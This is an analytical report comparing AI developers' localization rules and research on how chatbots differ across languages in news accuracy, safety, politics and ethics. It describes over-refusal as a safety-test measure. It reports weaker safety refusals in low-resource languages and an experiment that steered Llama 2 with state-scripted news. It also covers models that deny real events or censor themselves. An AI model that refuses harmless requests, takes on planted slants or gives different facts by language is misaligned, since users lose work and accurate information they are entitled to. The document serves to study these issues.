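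OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for countries that May, promising an alternative to authoritarian AI and naming "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control" as a democratic principle. A chatbot that taught civil servants the monarchy's official position would be hard to reconcile with these commitments.

Many of OpenAI's agreements with countries cover other things. Its partnership with Chile, which it announced in November 2026, covers training for civil servants and help for startups. The agreement is non-binding and specifies no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

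### Anthropic and other developers

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's behaviour specification for its Claude models, has no comparable rule on localization and discusses language mainly as a practical matter. An operator, meaning a business that uses Claude in its product, may stop users from changing the language of the replies. In one example, an operator asks for "formal English" and a user writes in French. Claude should consider whether the operator cared about the formality or the English. If the context does not make this clear, Claude might reply formally in both English and French.

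Askell and colleagues prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. These drawbacks are especially serious across languages. If Claude answers a question differently in Korean and Polish, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it adapted sensibly to the context or made a mistake. A written rule on localization would give the reviewer something to compare the answers with.

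But several of Anthropic's protections also apply in products built by others. An operator may tell Claude not to discuss a subject, but Claude should still tell users that there is something it cannot help with, even if it can't say why. Operators may not make it give users false information that could deceive them. Claude's standard of honesty also rules out creating a false impression through selective emphasis. A ministry that used Claude could therefore keep it silent about Orva, but should not be able to make it present one side's account as the whole story. OpenAI's consumer notice would be more informative, since it gives the type of information and the reason.

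Other developers focus more on training data. In February 2025, the French company Mistral released Saba, a model trained on texts from the Middle East and South Asia. Mistral argued that general-purpose models, even multilingual ones, lack the cultural background and regional knowledge that local users need. This is a reason to give models better knowledge of a region, but it leaves open whether they should follow different rules there. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mainly list types of harmful output to avoid.

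The universities behind Apertus, Switzerland's national AI project, trained the model on text in more than a thousand languages and released it in September 2025. They also wrote a Swiss AI Charter, based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, and used it to shape the model's answers on contentious subjects. These norms can therefore reach speakers of every language the model handles, including a Tamil speaker in Chennai who downloads it.

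### Norms set by the state

In China, the state sets the norm. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or harms the country's image.

A technical document from February 2024 turns these duties into tests. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. The developer must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it is tested on. The second test discourages developers from meeting the first by refusing everything political,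 although the state decides which questions belong in which set.

These rules apply by territory, not by language. They cover an English question to a public chatbot in Shanghai but not a Chinese question to a foreign service in Singapore. However, if a Chinese developer trains a model to meet the requirements and releases its weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), someone in Madrid may get the same refusals as a user in China.

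The Chinese rules conflict directly with OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes a question about Tiananmen Square as an example. The approved answer describes the pro-democracy protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI treats both a refusal and an answer about the square's cultural significance as violations.

### One question from Madrid, Mexico City and Miami

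Three people ask a chatbot in Spanish whether they can disinherit an adult son. They share a language, but the correct answer for each depends on which law applies to them.

In Madrid, the civil code reserves two-thirds of an estate for children and their descendants, and a parent can exclude a child entirely only for reasons listed in the law. In Mexico City, parents can generally leave their property to anyone, but must provide for children who still depend on them. In Miami, a parent can leave an adult child nothing without giving a reason.

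A per-language norm for Spanish would be useless here, since any single answer would mislead somebody. OpenAI's ban on changing the substance of facts makes more sense as a rule about identical questions, since it can't mean that the three users should get identical answers. Anyone who asks what Spanish law allows should get the same account, whether they ask from Madrid or Miami and in Spanish or English.

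The user's country helps the model decide which law to explain first, but the user may need to know about more than one country's law. The person in Miami, for example, may have been born in Madrid and still own a flat there. If the model cannot tell which country's law the user needs, it can ask, or give the answer for each country in a sentence. Location also matters in emergencies. The Model Spec recommends suicide hotlines that suit the user's location, and the American number, 988, would not help someone in Madrid.

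Culture is a weaker guide. The model could reasonably use the vocabulary and forms of address usual in Mexico. But urging the user to reconcile with the son because Mexicans supposedly put family first would be guessing at the user's values from an accent. The user may have asked because the son was violent. What the user says about the family should count for more than survey findings about Mexicans.

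The Spanish-speaking user in Miami lives under the same law as an English-speaking neighbour. If the neighbour gets a clear answer and the Spanish speaker gets a refusal or a lecture, no local norm justifies the difference.

### Legitimacy, relevance and unequal facts

Supporters of local norms ask why a company in California should decide how a chatbot talks to people in Tallinn. The Oversight Board's minority made a similar argument about Zwarte Piet, warning that a foreign company's rule could distort a debate the Dutch were still having. Askell and colleagues share part of this concern. They want Claude to avoid making people's views more alike, because it talks to so many of them.

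OpenAI stresses the more practical argument, which is relevance. An Estonian student, for example, needs the Estonian curriculum. Another argument is about avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes efforts to build models in languages other than English and Mandarin, and quotes the view that "you don't want to be tethered to anybody else".

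The main objection is that people could get different facts because of where they live or which language they speak. OpenAI's rule on the balance of facts resembles the distinction Liliane Landor drew at the BBC between a different focus and a softer report, but the rule's legal exception weakens it. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might get only a notice that the request broke the law.

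Governments also tend to speak for a whole culture even though its members disagree. A developer has good reason to follow a curriculum that a ministry adopts after public debate when it builds a chatbot for schools, but much less reason to follow a political line that a government requests in a private contract, even if the government calls it local values. Most residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, who had no part in choosing the country's rules.

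Restrictions may also be ineffective. Albergotti argues that governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, because people can get around a model's restrictions or run an open-source model on their own phone. Someone who speaks two languages can ask again in the other one. If the chatbot then gives a different account of Orva, the user has learned something about the topic and may trust both answers less. A restrictive norm would mainly disadvantage people who speak only one language or lack the skill to install a model.

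Local norms are easiest to justify for laws, curricula, hotlines and forms of address, where people in different places need different things. The case for them is weakest on disputed events, where a government is most likely to ask for changes and users most need to hear the other side.

### Where the comparison with broadcasting breaks down

The BBC could change the Turkish service's practice on naming the dead without affecting the Persian service. But an AI model usually uses one set of weights for all its languages. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model. Training a model to be more deferential about rulers in Arabic might therefore change what it writes about them in Polish.

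A developer can limit such side effects with a prompt or a separate fine-tuned version, but then has to test each one whenever it replaces the underlying model. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after its launch, whereas the BBC relied on its 2013 ruling about "Yahud" for twelve years.

A model also has no local editor who could explain to an inquiry like the Stephens review why a story did not run. If a user asks a chatbot why it left out the families' account of the shooting, it will generate an explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with what produced the first answer.

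The conversations are also private. Anyone with a radio could check what Radio Free Europe's Hungarian desk was broadcasting. A journalist can put test questions to ChatGPT but cannot see what it told a voter in Mexico City the night before an election. OpenAI could sample real conversations, but they contain medical worries and family quarrels as well as political questions, and reading them without users' consent would conflict with its promise of privacy.

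No organisation could read all the output anyway. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in May 2026. If each received only one answer a week, and a reviewer needed one minute per answer, the reading would take

900,000,000 ÷ 60 = 15 million hours

or more than 8,000 years of full-time work for each week of output. Sampling is still possible, and a random sample need be no larger than for the BBC's articles, because the total number of answers hardly matters. But a developer needs such a sample for each language, and a fault that appears only in questions about one town will almost never turn up in it.

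AI users have one advantage over listeners to the BBC's Hindi bulletin from Bush House, who could not ask what the newsroom had left out. ChatGPT users can ask what the other side says about Orva, or request the same answer in another language, but they are unlikely to do so unless they already suspect that something is missing.

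## Measured differences in AI behaviour between languages

Few users compare a chatbot's answers in two languages, but researchers who have done so found differences in how accurately chatbots answer questions about news, how they respond to harmful requests, how they treat political disputes and how they make moral judgements. Many of the tests provide little evidence of how large these differences are or what causes them.

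### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of factual quality. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. The questions came from real searches, and one was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions, and four asked in English. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

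The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and 271 of their journalists rated 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant wrote each one. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. Poor sourcing was the most common (31 per cent of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent). Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sources, while the other three assistants ranged from 30 to 37 per cent.

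Each broadcaster rated one set of about 120 answers, except for one that rated a set in each of two languages, making 23 sets in all. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 per cent in the best set to 67 per cent in the worst. Chance would usually move a set's share by no more than about 9 points either way, so the sets really did differ. Besides language, they differed in the websites the assistants drew on, and perhaps in how strict each broadcaster's journalists were. The results in English show how much these other differences can matter. Deutsche Welle found significant problems in 53 per cent of its answers, while the BBC found them in 37 per cent of 237 answers, some of which were to extra questions of its own.

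The EBU warned that it had not designed the study to compare languages, but its press release called the problem systemic and "not tied to language, market or AI assistant" (EBU, 2025). The study supports this only in the sense that every language and assistant had problems. It cannot show that problems were equally common across languages, and Gemini's rate of problems was twice that of any other assistant.

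The assistants were significantly less likely to omit source links altogether when they answered in English, a difference that takes less judgement to measure than accuracy. The Georgian broadcaster GPB also noticed that most answers to its questions relied on English-language summaries, although it had asked for its own reports. Georgians may therefore need to read English to check such answers.

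In one pair of answers, the facts given seemed to depend on the audience. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, the answer was that he had, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer in Dutch to the Flemish broadcaster VRT named the European Union as the main target. A local angle is normal in journalism, but these two answers contradict each other. The broadcasters used different assistants and asked for different sources, so the example doesn't show that language caused the contradiction.

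The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures come from older versions of the products. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's standard model even before the report came out. The BBC's results had improved from 51 to 37 per cent since its first test, published in February 2025, so the current rate may well be lower.

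### Harmful and harmless requests

A safety test has to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests in each language and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). A model that refused everything in Swahili would get a perfect score on the first measure but be useless to Swahili speakers. The EBU's study recorded only 17 refusals among 3,113 questions about the news, too few to compare languages.

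Most safety research has focused on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely spoken languages other than English had received very little attention.

Studies that compare languages mostly find weaker protection outside English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found that safety training in English only partly carried over to other languages. ChatGPT did worst when a request was not openly violent and it needed common sense to see that someone could get hurt. *MPO* (2025) found that three small open models favoured safe answers over unsafe ones less strongly in languages for which developers have less text. It compared six languages using only 100 questions, which Google's software had translated.

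In a joint exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute published in June 2025, national AI safety institutes also tested two open models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The models were not the most capable even then, and developers have released several generations since, so the results are better evidence that such gaps occur than of how large they are now.

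### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

The widest comparison on political questions covers Russia's war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements in 112 languages. The statements came in pairs, such as one that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war and another that Russia's expansionist foreign policy does. Each model rated every statement ten times in each language, which produced 67,200 ratings.

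Chupilkin then subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The result can range from -100 (complete agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (complete agreement with the Russian side).

| Language | Average of the three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | -70.5 |
| Swedish | -53.9 |
| Russian | -45.0 |
| Mandarin (simplified characters) | -42.7 |
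| Sango (Central African Republic) | -27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but to very different degrees. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian ratings had generally given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies. The correlation was -0.71, where -1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. The link with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38.

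The Sango result may have a simpler explanation than politics. A model that handles Sango poorly may give middling ratings to statements from both sides, which would move the balance towards zero and look like a shift towards Russia. Chupilkin checked the translations only with software, so some statements may also have been unclear. This explanation is much less plausible for Russian and Mandarin, because developers have plenty of text in those languages. The gap of more than 25 points between Ukrainian and Russian is therefore better evidence than the Sango result that political answers vary with language.

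People rarely ask a chatbot to rate statements, and models may answer differently when they can reply freely. Policy Genome, a group that audits models for clients, asks open questions instead. In September 2026 it ran 23 audits of seven current models, published in its *Narrative Monitor*. They include clear examples of several kinds of difference between languages.

Policy Genome asked Qwen3.7 Plus, a Chinese model, why a court had annulled the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. The model confirmed the annulment when asked in Russian, but denied it had happened in two of three test rounds in English and Romanian. When Policy Genome reworded the question, the model confirmed the annulment every time in English, so language was only part of the cause.

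Policy Genome asked Grok 4.6 five times each in Ukrainian and French whether Marine Le Pen's party, the National Rally, is pro-Russian. The Ukrainian answers all opened with "yes" and the French ones with "no", but they were otherwise fairly similar. Answers in both languages described the party's ties to Russia. They opened differently because the French answers reserved "pro-Russian" for something narrower, such as acting on the Kremlin's behalf.

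When Policy Genome asked GPT-5.6 Sol about Russian interference in France's presidential elections, its answers in English, German and Russian mentioned attacks on possible candidates for 2027, but its French answers never did. French voters, who had the most use for this information, were the ones who missed it. OpenAI forbids localization from changing the balance of facts, but nothing suggests that anyone decided on this omission. The question also didn't name an election year, which may explain part of the difference.

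Policy Genome chose contentious subjects and put its most striking results first, so these cases do not show how often answers differ between languages. On two questions about American elections, it confirmed no difference in meaning for any of the seven models.

The language of a question can also affect which pages a model finds on the web. In Policy Genome's audits, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. A page in the results may not have influenced the answer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, reported that it had earlier put 60 queries in each of five languages to four chatbots. According to Euronews, about one in five answers used Russian propaganda sites as sources. Many of the questions were deliberately biased or malicious, and answers to these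 used such sources more often, so ordinary users probably see them less.

### Moral judgements

A moral dilemma has no answer that a researcher can look up, unlike the question of whether Romania annulled an election. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. It compared their answers with the choices millions of people made in an earlier survey, and found that the models matched human preferences much better in some languages than in others. A poor match could mean that a model has absorbed another culture's values, or merely that it misread the dilemma.

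In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) showed ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend that hinted at mild depression, and asked for an assessment and recommendations. They varied the language between Chinese and English, and separately told the models to respond as people in China or the United States would. This design can distinguish the effect of language from that of culture, and they found that both influenced the answers.

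The distinction matters for someone in Toronto who writes in Chinese. If the language alone changes the advice, the model is treating that person's choice of language as evidence of how they see mental illness. However, the experiment used only one message, and asking a model to imitate people from a country is likely to produce stereotypes.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that a developer tests a model with 200 prompts in English and the same 200 in Swahili. The model handles 98 per cent correctly in English and 94 per cent in Swahili, or 196 prompts against 188. Four points sounds small, but it means that the model fails three times as often in Swahili. The usual margin of error for the gap, at 95 per cent confidence, is

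1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 200 + 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Halving the margin would take about 800 prompts in each language. Comparing the results prompt by prompt may also narrow the margin, since both sets contain the same requests. A developer who compares twenty languages with English should expect about one gap to appear statistically significant by chance, even if the model is equally good in all of them.

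The margin covers only sampling error. It holds only if the prompts mean the same in both languages and the grader marked every answer correctly. If the grader wrongly failed four of the Swahili answers, the real gap in the sample would be 2 points, with a margin of about 3.3, and the developer could no longer be confident that there was a gap.

Translation can easily cause errors of that size. A translator may soften a dangerous request so much that the model is right to answer it, or make a harmless one sound like a threat, as a literal translation of "marg bar" does. Machine translation tends to be worst in the languages where models are weakest, so translated tests are least reliable in the languages where developers most need them. Prompts that native speakers write avoid this problem and can cover local dangers that an English list would miss, but then the test is no longer the same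 in every language.

Researchers usually have another AI model grade the answers, because thousands of answers in ten languages would require many human readers. But the grader may be weak in Swahili, for example, and in the safety institutes' joint exercise, the AI grader's reliability compared with human reviewers varied. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety tests record only whether the model refused. These tests can miss an answer that implicitly accepts a user's dangerous premise, and in languages where a model is very weak, they can fail to distinguish broken grammar from unsafe behaviour.

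Native speakers are better judges than an automatic grader, but they are slow and hard to find, and they also disagree with one another, as evaluators of translations do. The EBU's journalists rated about ten answers each, and more than four months passed between the last answer and the published report. It takes less work for native speakers to grade a random sample in each language and for the developer to use their grades to estimate how often the automatic grader is wrong.

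### Training data, safety training and policy

A model can behave differently across languages because of its training text, too little safety training in one language, or a deliberate restriction. If the model searches the web, the pages it finds can also cause differences. Researchers can rarely identify the cause from the answers alone, but some comparisons narrow down the possibilities.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
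|---|---|
| One model, two languages, web search off | Something in the model or its filters, not the search results |
| The same question with web search on and off | The pages the search found |
| Models from two countries, same language | The developers' data, training or policy, in some combination |
| One open model before and after extra training | The material added in that training |

Policy Genome's audits rule out web search as the only cause in two cases. Qwen denied the Romanian annulment with search turned off, and Grok gave its two verdicts on Le Pen's party whether search was on or off.

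The evidence is strongest for training data, because researchers have changed the data and observed the effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, first searched a large public collection of training text for Chinese state-coordinated news. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with that news, or 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese-language text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material.

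Researchers gave Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, extra training on news scripted by China's government. After 6,400 articles, the model answered questions asked in Chinese about that government more favourably than before almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese news from the same dates and on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did training on ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

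Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model. Waight and colleagues instead showed that commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from the state-coordinated articles, and that GPT-3.5 answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models also portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Each result has other possible explanations, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, but the results together make training data the most likely cause. The case is weaker for the war in Ukraine, because Chupilkin did not trace any statement to training text.

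Deliberate policy is easiest to recognise when the restriction is public, as with China's rules for chatbots, or when a model's behaviour suggests that something is blocking its answers. In January 2026 Policy Genome published a test of six chatbots using seven questions based on Russian propaganda. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer in English and was also caught censoring itself, according to Euronews. Policy Genome's founder, Samokhodskyi, writes that its Russian answers blamed Ukraine for starting the war and called the Bucha massacre staged. Poor English could explain the refusal but not the self-censorship. The Russian answers are harder to attribute to policy, since a model trained mostly on Russian state media might repeat the same claims without any instruction.

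The same difficulty affects comparisons between Chinese and American models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese developers use different data, partly for non-political reasons. But decades of censorship have also shaped that data, so a government can influence a model without instructing its developer. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* likewise reports that the effects of training data, supported languages and moderation policy are hard to separate, because a developer's home region influences all of them.

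Missing safety training is also hard to identify from a model's answers alone. A model that answers a harmful request in Telugu may never have learned to refuse in Telugu, or may not have understood the request. *The Language Barrier* (2024) tested this by training a model on the same safety examples translated into different languages. Training in a widely used language reduced harmful answers, but training in languages with little text brought little or no improvement, probably because the model didn't understand those languages well enough for safety training to work.

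### Fixes that researchers have tested

Translating the safety examples is therefore not enough for every language. *MPO* trains a model to favour safe answers in other languages as strongly as it already does in English, its strongest language. The three open models tested became safer without losing general ability. The method can work only as far as the model's English behaviour is sound, and the tested models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

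A country that distrusts a foreign model's politics may prefer to adapt a model to its own language. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested whether this protects users from propaganda. They compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three versions adapted by others, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. They asked all four, in Ukrainian, Russian and English, about ten Russian narratives on the war. When the questions were in Russian, the answers from one of the Ukrainian versions resisted the propaganda least, and those from the Russian version rejected it most firmly.

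Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the form of the question mattered more than the community a model was meant for. They tested only ten narratives and one family of models, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. But many Ukrainians also speak Russian, and a developer who tested the Ukrainian version only in Ukrainian would have missed the weakness.
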